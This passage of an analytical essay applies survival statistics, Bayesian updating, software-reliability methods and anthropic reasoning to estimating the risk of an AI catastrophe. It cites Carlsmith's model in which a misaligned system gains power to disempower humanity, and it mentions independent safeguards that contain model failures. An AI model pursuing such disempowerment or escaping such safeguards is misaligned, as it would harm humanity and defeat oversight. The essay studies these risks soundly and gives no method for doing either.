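With constant hazards, the shortcut of using the average hazard always underestimates the chance of survival. The curve e^(−λt) is convex in λ, so the average of its values at several hazards is higher than its value at the average hazard (Jensen's inequality). The shortcut still counts the dangerous world's hazard in year 50, when that world has almost certainly ended.

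Someone who knows only that the 50-year risk is 61 percent can make the same mistake in reverse by spreading it evenly, which gives a hazard of 0.019 a year. The hazard in the first year is 0.0525, nearly three times as high. Samotsvety's takeover forecast gives about 0.004 a year when spread evenly. If the forecasters' uncertainty followed a wide gamma distribution with shape a = 0.25, the same forecast would imply about 0.007 a year at the start and less later.

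When hazards rise within worlds, holding the aggregate hazard constant can understate the risk. In the earlier example with 3 percent growth a year, the aggregate hazard has fallen to 0.0145 by year 30. Holding it there for the next twenty years gives a 25 percent risk over that period. The correct figure is 29 percent, because the aggregate has nearly stopped falling and is about to climb.

### Weitzman's discount rates

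Economists use the same mathematics to value benefits centuries away when future interest rates are unknown. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) proposed averaging the discount factors (the present values of a future dollar) rather than the rates themselves.

Suppose the interest rate will be either 1 or 7 percent, with even odds. A dollar in a hundred years is worth 37 cents today at the low rate and a tenth of a cent at the high one. The average is 18 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7 percent. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent would give less than 2 cents.

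Weitzman proves that the effective interest rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. He also proves that when each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates. Replacing the interest rates with hazards gives the slope formula.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies the idea to extinction. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction rate of 0.1 percent a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. The expected future is 1,000 years under Stern's rate and 10,000 years under a rate ten times lower, so someone who finds both equally credible should expect 5,500 years. A constant rate with that expectation would be 0.018 percent a year, much nearer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. Averaging the two rates instead gives 0.055 percent, which implies an expected future of only about 1,800 years.

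The weights mean different things in the two problems. In Weitzman's, they are shares of present value, and people living in the distant future will know what interest rates turned out to be. In the hazard model, they are the beliefs an observer should hold after surviving until then with no other evidence. Relatedly, Halevy mentions that choices made with an uncertain hazard can be consistent over time, whereas Weitzman's framework leads people to revise their plans.

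Weitzman's result also set off a long dispute among economists. If a planner compares projects by their expected value at a future date instead of today, the effective rate seems to rise towards the highest possible one. Freeman (2010) argues that this rule can reject projects that would make people better off, and that Weitzman is right within his own model. The dispute doesn't arise for hazards, because the ordinary rules of probability make the overall probability of survival the average of the survival probabilities in each world.

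Weitzman's condition that the differences between scenarios must last does carry over, however. He expects his result to hold approximately if interest rates drift back to a common average very slowly, but only over periods too short for them to get there. The hazard from AI might drift too, as governments change or developers adopt new methods. Suppose that every ten years a fair coin decides whether the next decade's hazard is 0.10 or 0.005 a year. Surviving one decade is then no evidence about the hazard in the next. The chance of surviving each decade is 66 percent, and the risk over 50 years is 88 percent, compared with 61 percent if a single coin flip set the hazard permanently. The aggregate hazard still falls within each decade, but it returns to 0.0525 at the start of the next one.

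### Froolow's low-risk worlds

Most estimates of AI risk are single numbers. An exception is *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay that a forum user called Froolow entered in the philanthropic Future Fund's prize competition. It applies the method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to explain why humanity has seen no sign of aliens.

Froolow started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps. For example, aligned systems must be harder to build than misaligned ones that look useful, and some misaligned system must gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In a survey, 42 people gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The averages ranged from 57 to 97 percent, and multiplying them gives an 18.7 percent risk.

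Froolow then simulated 5,000 worlds, picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. A single low answer is enough to make a world fairly safe, because multiplying by other probabilities can't raise the product. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3 percent, while around 5 percent had a risk of 50 percent or more. Froolow's headline estimate, the geometric mean over the worlds, was 1.6 percent.

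The essay is most useful for showing how widely risk varies across possible worlds. Its headline figure of 1.6 percent is much harder to defend. If 5 percent of worlds carry a risk of at least 50 percent, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe. The essay suggests that a simple average might be around 15 percent, and one commenter on the forum put it at 9.65 percent. Spreading estimates over worlds cannot by itself lower the average, because the average of a product of independent numbers equals the product of their averages.

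Froolow's geometric mean averages the log odds and converts the result back into a probability. In the two-world example, the same method errs in the opposite direction, giving a 50-year risk of 87 percent, well above the correct 61 percent.

Froolow replied that the survey answers are forecasts, and that there are decent arguments for pooling different people's forecasts by the geometric mean of the odds. That is a fair defence of using the geometric mean to combine several opinions about one number. One commenter sensibly suggested using it to pool the experts' answers about each step, then using an ordinary average to combine the resulting worlds. When the worlds represent ways things might really be, as they do when Froolow concludes that we probably live in a low-risk one, only the ordinary average gives the total risk. Froolow also argued that the whole distribution matters more than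 any single summary, since a world with a 1 percent risk and a world with a 50 percent risk call for different responses.

The distribution itself also depends on treating the six steps as independent, and Froolow calls the method "incredibly brittle" if they are not. Someone who thinks AI is hard to align may also think it is hard to contain, but the simulation picks each answer from a different person, which removes the correlation. For example, if two steps each have an even chance of being assigned a probability of 10 or 90 percent, the average risk of both happening is 25 percent when the probabilities are drawn independently and 41 percent when they are always both high or both low.

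The model also assumes that catastrophe requires every step to go wrong, which favours low totals. A model with several separate routes to catastrophe could easily give higher ones. Froolow tested a version with four steps instead of six and found fewer worlds with extremely low risk, but the geometric mean barely changed. This is some evidence that the number of steps has little effect on the mean, but the test did not cover other routes to catastrophe.

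The essay's most serious limitation for a hazard model is that it considers only one AI system, the one that comes closest to causing a catastrophe. Froolow acknowledges that containing it might not mean containing the next. A rough calculation can use a gamma distribution of cumulative hazards with a shape parameter a of about 0.27, which has about the same median and the same share of very dangerous worlds as Froolow's simulation, and an average risk of 11 percent. If ten generations of AI each carried the same hazard as the first, the total risk would be 40 percent. This is less than the 70 percent that comes from treating 11 percent as a known risk for every generation, because surviving the early generations makes the safer worlds more probable. Even in a world with a 3 percent risk per generation, the total risk would reach 26 percent after ten generations and approach certainty if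 they kept coming at the same risk.

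## How much should survival so far lower the estimate?

Three years without a catastrophe lower the probability of the dangerous world only from 50 percent to 43 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule and ignores for now that only survivors can observe survival. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each world by its chance of surviving t years, which is e^(−λt) for a constant hazard λ, and then rescales the results to sum to one. The chance of surviving three years is 0.741 in the dangerous world (0.10 a year) and 0.985 in the safer one (0.005 a year), so even odds become 0.741 to 0.985, or 43 percent for the dangerous world. The aggregate hazard falls from 0.0525 a year to 0.0458.

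Each later year of survival lowers the odds of the dangerous world at the same slow rate. The odds halve every 7.3 years, and the probability takes 48 years to fall to 1 percent.

As with the crate of pumps, averaging over a mixture and updating on survival are the same calculation. Barlow (1985) made this point for engineers in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, explaining that if a unit's failure rate is constant but unknown, its predicted rate falls as the unit survives, whatever the observer's prior. Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993) gave a simpler version in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, with time passing in separate steps. Mi (1998) explained the same fall without Bayes in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, using the rising share of strong units in a mixed population.

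### How far the prior decides the answer

Survival is strong evidence only for someone who did not expect it. It multiplies each world's probability by the chance of surviving in that world, which is at most 1, divided by the overall chance of surviving. In the two-world example, the overall chance of surviving three years was 86 percent, so survival could raise a world's probability by a factor of at most 1/0.86, or 1.16. An observer who was 99 percent sure of surviving those years can shift at most one percentage point of probability from some worlds to others.

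The next table gives the risk of catastrophe in the coming year for five starting beliefs, assuming the hazard in each world is constant.

| Starting belief | At the start | After 3 safe years | After 30 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worlds, even odds | 5.0% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Gamma, a = 1, b = 20 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gamma, a = 0.25, b = 5 | 4.5% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Laplace's rule, counting in years | 50% | 20% | 3.1% |
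| Every hazard rate equally likely | no answer | 25% | 3.2% |

The gamma rows use the frailty formulas from the previous section. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, an essay on predicting how long a web service will last, shows that a prior with a = 1 has the same effect as extra time already survived. An observer with b = 20 reasons like someone who began with no opinion and has already watched twenty safe years.

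Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every yearly probability of catastrophe from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. After n safe years, the chance that the next is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 4/5 after three years. The answer depends on the unit of time. Counting 36 safe months instead of three safe years gives a risk of 24.5 percent for the next twelve months, not 20 percent. The continuous-time version, in the last row, doesn't depend on the unit. After a safe period of length t₀, the chance of surviving a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t).

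*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same formula for software that has run without failure. The formula gives such software a 50% chance of running as long again without failing. Three years without an AI catastrophe would therefore justify only a 50% chance of another three.

The estimates in the last two rows fall furthest because those observers initially expected catastrophe almost at once. Someone who reports that a few safe years have greatly reduced their estimate of the risk must have started with a very high one.

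The rule of three needs no prior, but it gives an upper limit on the hazard rather than an updated estimate. The limit is the hazard that would have left only a 5 percent chance of no catastrophe so far, which is about 3 divided by the number of years observed. After three years, the limit is 1 a year, which is higher than almost anyone's estimate. Excluding the dangerous world's hazard of 0.10 would take 30 years without a catastrophe, and excluding the safer world's 0.005 would take 600.

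In most statistical problems, enough data makes the prior nearly irrelevant, but when the record contains no failures, part of the prior continues to matter. Under a gamma prior, the aggregate hazard after t safe years is a/(b + t). As t grows, b matters less, but the hazard stays proportional to a. An observer with a = 0.25 will therefore eventually estimate about a quarter of the hazard that an observer with a = 1 does.

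Littlewood and Strigini consider a buyer who wants software with an even chance of running for a million hours, when it has passed a thousand-hour test. They look for gamma priors that would justify the buyer's confidence after the test. One that just suffices gives the software a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. They conclude that the buyer must essentially believe in the software from the start. The only exception is a prior that gave the software a large chance of failing during the test. Someone who infers an even chance of 3,000 more safe years from three is extrapolating by the same factor of a thousand.

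### Exposure

A year without a catastrophe counts as evidence only to the extent that a catastrophe could have happened in it. If hazards change over time, the factor e^(−λt) becomes e^(−H), where H is that world's cumulative hazard so far. During years when AI was too weak to cause a catastrophe in any world, H stays at zero in every world, so every factor is 1 and the odds do not change.

Suppose AI has existed for thirty years without a catastrophe, but only the systems of the last three years could have caused one. Counting all thirty years equally would cut the probability of the dangerous world to 5.5 percent, while counting only the last three leaves it at 43 percent. If the hazards in the first 27 years were 1 percent of their later values instead of zero, including those years would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point.

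If use of AI doubles every year, the coming year will bring about as much use as all previous years together. An observer who began by treating every hazard per use as equally likely would then estimate a 50 percent risk for each new year, no matter how many years have passed safely. With a gamma prior and a = 0.25, the estimated yearly risk settles at 16 percent. This is the same plateau as in the previous section, but here it arises because the exposure to come grows as fast as the safe record.

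Software engineers have had the same difficulty applying evidence from one setting to another. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict later reliability only if the test cases resemble later use, and that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They also consider whether a development method that has always worked can be trusted with the next product. If nothing else is known about the method, Laplace's rule gives it a 90 percent chance of succeeding again after eight successes. Even that figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones, and they found no convincing way to measure similarity for software. A developer whose alignment methods have worked on eight successive AI models has the same problem, made worse because the ninth model is meant to be more capable.

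Some faults also cause errors too rarely to show up in any realistic operating record. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

### Alexander's argument about caution

Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues against the common habit of treating safe experience as a refutation of whoever urged caution. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that nobody knows whether 100 milligrams of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies.

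The doctor never predicted that a particular dose would kill. Alexander puts numbers on a similar case, the fear that sending Ukraine a new type of weapon might lead Russia to use a nuclear one. Suppose each new weapon carries a 2 percent risk under one theory and none under another. After three safe deliveries, the odds on the first theory are multiplied by 0.98³, or about 0.94. Someone who began at even odds should now give the first theory a probability of about 48.5 percent. It would take about 35 safe deliveries in total to lower that probability to one third.

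On AI, Alexander is answering critics of SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of the largest models. The critics said that safety advocates had already worried about models trained with 10²³ and then 10²⁴ computing operations, and that both had turned out to be harmless. He replies that the danger should grow with capability, as it does with the dose of a drug, so both sides expected less capable models to be safe.

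Survival so far is less reassuring if the risk in the 2 percent example grows with each step. Suppose that under the dangerous theory the risk is 0.1 percent at the first step, then 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 percent, while under the rival theory it is still zero. If the two theories start out equally likely, three safe steps lower the probability of the dangerous one only to 49.6 percent. Averaged over both theories, the risk of the next step is then 1.5 percent, thirty times the 0.05 percent risk of the first, so the observer has good reason to be more careful than at the start.

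The comparison with drugs assumes that AI becomes catastrophic at some level of capability, as any drug becomes toxic at some dose, and people dispute this. Alexander says that it would be surprising if AI could never hack important systems or help terrorists. That is plausible, but the claim that AI could cause an irreversible loss of control is much stronger. An observer should therefore leave some probability that no level of capability leads to such a loss.

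### A threshold at an unknown level

Suppose AI will pass through ten levels of capability, exactly one of which triggers a catastrophe, and each level is equally likely to be the one that does. The risk at the first level is 1/10. If AI passes that level safely, nine candidates remain, so the risk at the second is 1/9. After another safe level the risk is 1/8, and after nine safe levels the tenth is certain to trigger the catastrophe.

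In this example, each possible position of the threshold is a "world" in which the hazard is zero until it suddenly jumps. The example does not contradict the rule that the aggregate hazard falls, because that rule applies to worlds with constant hazards. Survival still rules out the worlds in which the danger came early, leaving those in which it is yet to come.

The next table adds an observer who gives even odds that none of the ten levels is dangerous.

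| Levels passed safely | Next-level risk if one level is certainly dangerous | Next-level risk with even odds that none is | Probability that danger lies ahead, with even odds that none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 11% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 5.6% | 44% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.7% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

For the second observer, the chance of ever meeting a catastrophe falls with each safe level, while the risk at the next level rises. People arguing for calm and for caution could therefore each accurately cite a different column.

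Whether the risk rises at the next level depends on where people expect the threshold to be. If the probability that the threshold is at the first level is 1/2, at the second 1/4, at the third 1/8, and so on without end, the risk at each level, given survival so far, is 50 percent. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the risk falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, as in Laplace's rule. A threshold model and a model with a constant unknown hazard can therefore make identical predictions. A safe record can't distinguish between two such models, so choosing one requires an understanding of how AI might cause a catastrophe.

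### When failed warnings should cost trust

Alexander defends people who give low probabilities. He accepts that his defense does not cover his invented character Penny Panic, who announces before every election that one party will end democracy if it wins. Penny should lose little credibility after a few uneventful terms if she puts the chance at 2 percent a term, but she should lose credibility quickly if she puts it at 98 percent.

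The same rule applies to warnings about AI. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.5 percent, another warns that it is higher, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. After three years without a catastrophe, the observer should revise those odds as follows.

| Yearly risk in the warning | Probability that the warner is right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49% |
| 10% | 43% |
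| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

Critics of AI warnings say that the record looks like the bottom of this table. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus endorses the writer Casey Mock's verdict that the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". Marcus has long thought that projections of imminent artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) were badly wrong. He adds that they did harm by speeding up the race to build such systems.

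This is a fair reason to discount forecasters who gave confident early dates. But it concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be, and the speed of progress in 2026 has weakened the complaint about timing too. If powerful AI arrives late, there has also been less exposure to it so far, so the safe years are weaker evidence about the danger.

The magazine Reason (2023) argues more broadly, from the history of failed prophecies, that people should be skeptical of fears about AI. It cites S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution, who predicted that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct by 2000, and the geologist Colin Campbell, who thought that a peak in oil production might even lead to human extinction. These examples suggest that experts' predictions of disaster are often wrong, which is a reason for a lower prior. However, they provide no safe exposure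 to powerful AI, so they cannot substitute for a track record.

Observers who lose trust in a forecaster should also go back to their own earlier estimate, not to zero. If a pundit wrongly predicts that an elderly politician will die this year, the best estimate for next year is still the actuarial table's figure, which is slightly higher because the politician is a year older.

A warning's specificity matters as much as its probability. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if someone predicts danger at a stated amount of computing power, models that pass that point safely would prove the prediction wrong, but they wouldn't disprove "AI will be worrying at some point." The vaguer warning is harder to disprove because it rules out less. People who want credit for being right about AI danger should say in advance what amount of computing power, if passed safely, would change their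 minds.

### When growing worry is predictable

Many people have become more worried as AI has improved, which may seem odd if survival pushes estimates down. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, asks when this growing worry makes sense. He points out that a good Bayesian can sometimes predict the direction of the next update, contrary to what some people say. Today's probability has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, but one direction can be much more likely than the other if the unlikely change is larger.

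One of his examples, from the researcher Katja Grace, is a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream telling passengers so. The passenger has an 80 percent chance of seeing no sign, which would raise the estimated risk to 10 percent, and a 20 percent chance of seeing one, which would lower it to zero. The average is still 8 percent, though the passenger should expect to become more worried.

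Someone might think that very advanced AI is likely but not certain, and that it would carry a small risk of catastrophe. Each year of rapid progress makes it less likely that AI will stall before reaching that level. This person should therefore expect their estimated chance of catastrophe to rise until very advanced AI arrives, and to fall afterwards if all goes well. This pattern requires that little evidence about how dangerous very advanced AI would be arrives early. If tests of current models reveal much about the danger of later ones, the estimate need not rise first.

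The averaging rule also limits how likely a large rise in the estimate can be. Someone whose estimate is 1 percent should see at most a 50 percent chance of it ever reaching 2 percent, and at most a 10 percent chance of it ever reaching 10 percent. If they thought a rise to 2 percent was more likely than that, the average of their possible future estimates would exceed 1 percent.

Carlsmith applies his rule to his own estimates. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the probability of the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent. Together these implied that if such AI arrived, he would be about 92 percent confident of a good outcome. On reflection he expected to be more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. Under the rule, he should have thought such a change less than 50 percent likely. He allows that he may have received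 new evidence, but also that the first number may have been wrong, in which case there is no value in staying consistent with it.

Carlsmith is equally critical of worriers who let evidence raise their concern but let only theoretical arguments reduce it. If a frightening test result would have raised their estimate of the risk, a reassuring one has to lower it, even if only slightly.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

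Engineers who certify safety-critical software cannot choose a prior freely, because a convenient choice could make a dangerous system look safe. Since the late 2000s, a group centred on City, University of London has developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the part of a prior that they can defend, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure rate is below this target". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

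*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out a simple case. An expert believes, with probability 1 − x, that a system fails on at most a fraction y of the occasions when someone needs it. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y and the remaining x on certain failure. The probability of failure is then x + y − xy, which is never lower than the expert's doubt, x. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 from a bound of 1 in 10,000, the expert needs 99.91 percent confidence in that bound.

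Failure-free operation lowers the worst-case estimate quickly at first. The same formulas can be applied to a hypothetical observer who faces a constant yearly risk of AI catastrophe and is 95 percent confident that it is at most 0.1 percent. Before any safe years, the worst-case probability of catastrophe in the next year is 5.1 percent. It falls to 0.64 percent after three safe years and 0.16 percent after thirty.

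This looks much more encouraging than the two-world example, but the two agree, because a short safe record rules out extreme danger but is only weak evidence against moderate danger. At the start, the worst prior puts the 5 percent of doubt on certain catastrophe, which a single safe year rules out. After three safe years, the worst prior puts the doubt on a yearly risk of about 25 percent, and after thirty, on about 3 percent.

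The worst case also never falls below 0.1 percent, however long the record, because the observer made no claim about lower values. Bishop and colleagues show that the worst case can go lower if the observer gives some probability to the system having no faults. That may be reasonable for a simple device with a formal proof of correctness, but it is harder to defend for a large AI model.

Self-driving cars illustrate how much driving without a fatality it takes to demonstrate a low rate of fatal accidents. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per hundred million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for twelve and a half years (Strigini 2021).

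Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* how prior evidence changes that figure. If engineers are already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough even under the worst prior, compared with 476 million if they are only 10 percent confident. The sevenfold difference comes entirely from how much confidence the engineers could justify before testing the car on the road.

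Their results on new versions are the most directly relevant to AI. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million safe miles, and the company replaces it with version B.

- If B is certainly no worse than A, it needs no further miles.
- If the company is 99 percent confident of that, B needs about 19 million safe miles of its own.
- If it is 80 percent confident, B needs about 170 million, far more than A did.

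The last figure exceeds A's because the engineers' strong confidence in the target applied only to A. Zhao and colleagues also found that a longer record for A can eventually make it harder to show that B is safe. A very long record suggests that A was exceptionally safe, which makes it more plausible that B is less safe than A. For successive AI models, even 80 percent confidence that the new one is no more dangerous may be hard to justify, since developers build it to do things its predecessor could not.

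Conservative assumptions can also produce optimistic estimates. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior that gives the most pessimistic answer to one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, can give an optimistic answer to another, such as the average failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem with incomplete logs. If a log records that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log cautiously.

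More computing power has relaxed some of these limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their own argument almost twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and note that engineers can now simulate far more operation than before. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can detect failures. They still think that no feasible evidence could show some systems to be safe enough before use, and that society then has to decide openly whether to accept the risk.

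Regulators can also reduce how much they need to prove. At the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, the original plan required protection software that would fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that the plant could rely more on a simpler hardware backup, so a limit of 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software, and later testing supported that figure. An AI developer could similarly rely less on a model's good behaviour if independent safeguards would contain its failures and the same flaw could not defeat both the model's good behaviour and the safeguards.

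Another approach is to expand use only as fast as the evidence allows. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for self-driving cars. A small fleet drives first, and its safe miles justify a larger one. Staged releases of AI models follow a similar logic. But a company can withdraw its fleet after a fatal crash, whereas withdrawing an AI model after a catastrophe would be too late. A small release also limits the danger of catastrophe only if the number of users determines that danger.

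## Does survival count as evidence if only survivors can observe it?

Bayes' rule treats a safe year as something that might not have happened. But if a catastrophe would kill everyone, no one would be left to look back on it. Anyone who checks the record will find survival whether the risk is high or low, so survival may seem to be no evidence of how high the risk is.

In the two-world example, ordinary updating lowers the probability of the dangerous world from 50 percent to 5.5 percent after thirty years without a catastrophe. Someone who accepts the objection keeps it at 50 percent no matter how many safe years pass, and so estimates the risk over the next ten years at 34 percent instead of 8 percent. After only three safe years the two approaches differ little, since ordinary updating has lowered the probability only to 43 percent.

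### The anthropic shadow

The objection describes an observation selection effect, in which the data include only cases that left someone alive to observe them. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an extreme version in *Nature* in 2005. They argued that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out that something typically sterilizes a region like ours every thousand years, because any observers would necessarily find that they had been lucky.

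Their longer paper, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, avoids the problem by using the date of Earth's formation. If sterilizing events were frequent, intelligent species would mostly appear on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, late enough to suggest a rate of at most about one such event per billion years.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that people sometimes survive. In their example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in a million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 have no eruption and stay inhabited. The other 500 have one, and 50 of those stay inhabited. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9.1 percent, have an eruption in their past, and survivors who used that frequency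 as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger for deadlier disasters. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for disasters that nobody could survive.

They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. For this reason, they reject a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the idea but thinks the shadow's direct effect is modest and probably leaves Earth millions of habitable years. He worries more that a natural disaster may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off.

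### Existence as evidence

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that survivors should not correct their estimates upwards. The count of planets is made for a given eruption rate, whereas survivors are trying to estimate that rate, and their survival is evidence that it is low.

Suppose a planet's geologists find one eruption in the last eleven periods. They initially consider it equally likely that the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11, and they know that each eruption had a 90 percent chance of ending life. The full calculation favours 1/11, although 1/2 looks plausible because survivors would typically find about one eruption in eleven periods at that rate.

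- Life is 281 times as likely to last eleven periods at the lower rate.
- Among planets where life lasts that long, exactly one past eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate.
- Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of 72 to 1 for the lower rate.

Geologists on a planet where eruptions never kill anyone would also get 72 to 1. If p is the chance of an eruption and q the chance of surviving one, the probability of k eruptions in n periods, all survived, is proportional to

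p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k.

The factor q^k is the same for every value of p, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Ćirković and colleagues use the same expression in a more general model later in their paper, and it implies no upward correction there either.

If every eruption is fatal, survivors cannot have seen one, and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n, the probability of surviving n periods. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone resembles this case, so ordinary updating applies.

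Thomas traces the appeal of the objection to a misleading comparison with fishing. A net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch is no evidence about small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, even if only survivors can look back, we still have to ask how probable it was that anyone would survive.

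Toby Crisford's forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence even if only survivors can observe it. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again with either gun. Keeping the same gun gives a 99.8 percent chance of surviving the second round, compared with 0.2 percent for switching. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence should be indifferent between the guns.

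### Assumptions about self-location

The dispute is about how people should reason about who they are and when they live, which philosophers call self-location. Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth from a distance and faces no eruptions herself. She could have seen life on Earth end, so she can count its survival as evidence. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same facts about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas does not see how that could bear on the eruption rate.

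*Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) defends the principle behind this, that people who know who they are and what time it is should match their probabilities to the known chances. They should think the dangerous world had a 5 percent chance of lasting thirty years and the safer one an 86 percent chance, and should update on survival in the usual way.

Keeping the probability of the dangerous world at 50 percent requires a different assumption. One is that nobody should ever be surprised to exist, which leads to the bad advice about the guns. Crisford also considers a universe with very many inhabited planets that share the same unknown hazard, so some people reach year thirty whatever the hazard is. If observers reason as though they were picked at random from everyone alive in their own planet's year thirty, survival is no evidence about the hazard.

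But that group, known as the reference class, is arbitrary. Observers could just as well reason as if they were picked from everyone living in any year since the danger began. The table applies each approach to the two-world example, assuming many planets with constant populations.

| How observers locate themselves | Dangerous world, at the start | After 3 safe years | After 30 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
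| They know who and when they are, and match the known chances | 50% | 43% | 5.5% |
| As a random person living in the same year | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| As a random person from any year | 95% | 94% | 54% |

In the bottom row, survival lowers the odds of the dangerous world by the same factor as in the top row, but those odds start much higher. If histories are short, a larger share of all people live near the beginning, so finding oneself there is evidence for the dangerous world. This is the doomsday argument, which many philosophers have tried to refute.

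*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) defends the reply that a long-lived species gives each of us a better chance of existing. The principle of favouring worlds with more people for this reason is called the self-indication assumption. It exactly cancels the doomsday effect and restores the top row. Critics object that it would also make someone nearly certain, without any astronomical observations, that the universe contains as many people as possible.

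Thomas reaches the top row without treating existence as special evidence. He considers a 1/2 chance that humanity ends after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance that it ends after 100 quadrillion. According to the doomsday argument, learning that you are the 70 billionth person should multiply the odds of the early end by a million. Thomas holds that 1/2 is the right probability after you learn this, because you don't know where you are until then. He concedes that in a large enough universe there may be exact duplicates of each of us. Nobody would then fully know where they are, and his principle would favour worlds with more duplicates.

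The top row seems the best supported, because the middle row depends on a hand-picked reference class. But someone who takes the doomsday argument seriously has a reason to worry more than ordinary updating implies.

### The 200,000-year record

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies survival evidence to natural risks. It assumes a constant extinction rate and compares how probable different rates make humanity's survival so far, using one in 100 million a year as the baseline. A rate with a relative likelihood of 0.1 makes that survival a tenth as probable as the baseline does.

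| Record | Yearly risk at a relative likelihood of 0.1 | At one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, dated from an older fossil, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They then tested whether selection could have produced a misleadingly long record. A species can study its own past only after a step such as developing language or science, and they modelled the timing of that step in four ways. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, selection weakens the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. This is because a species facing a high extinction rate will probably die out unless it takes the step quickly. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step would normally take a million. The few species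 that succeed will do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists will find a record much shorter than 200,000 years.

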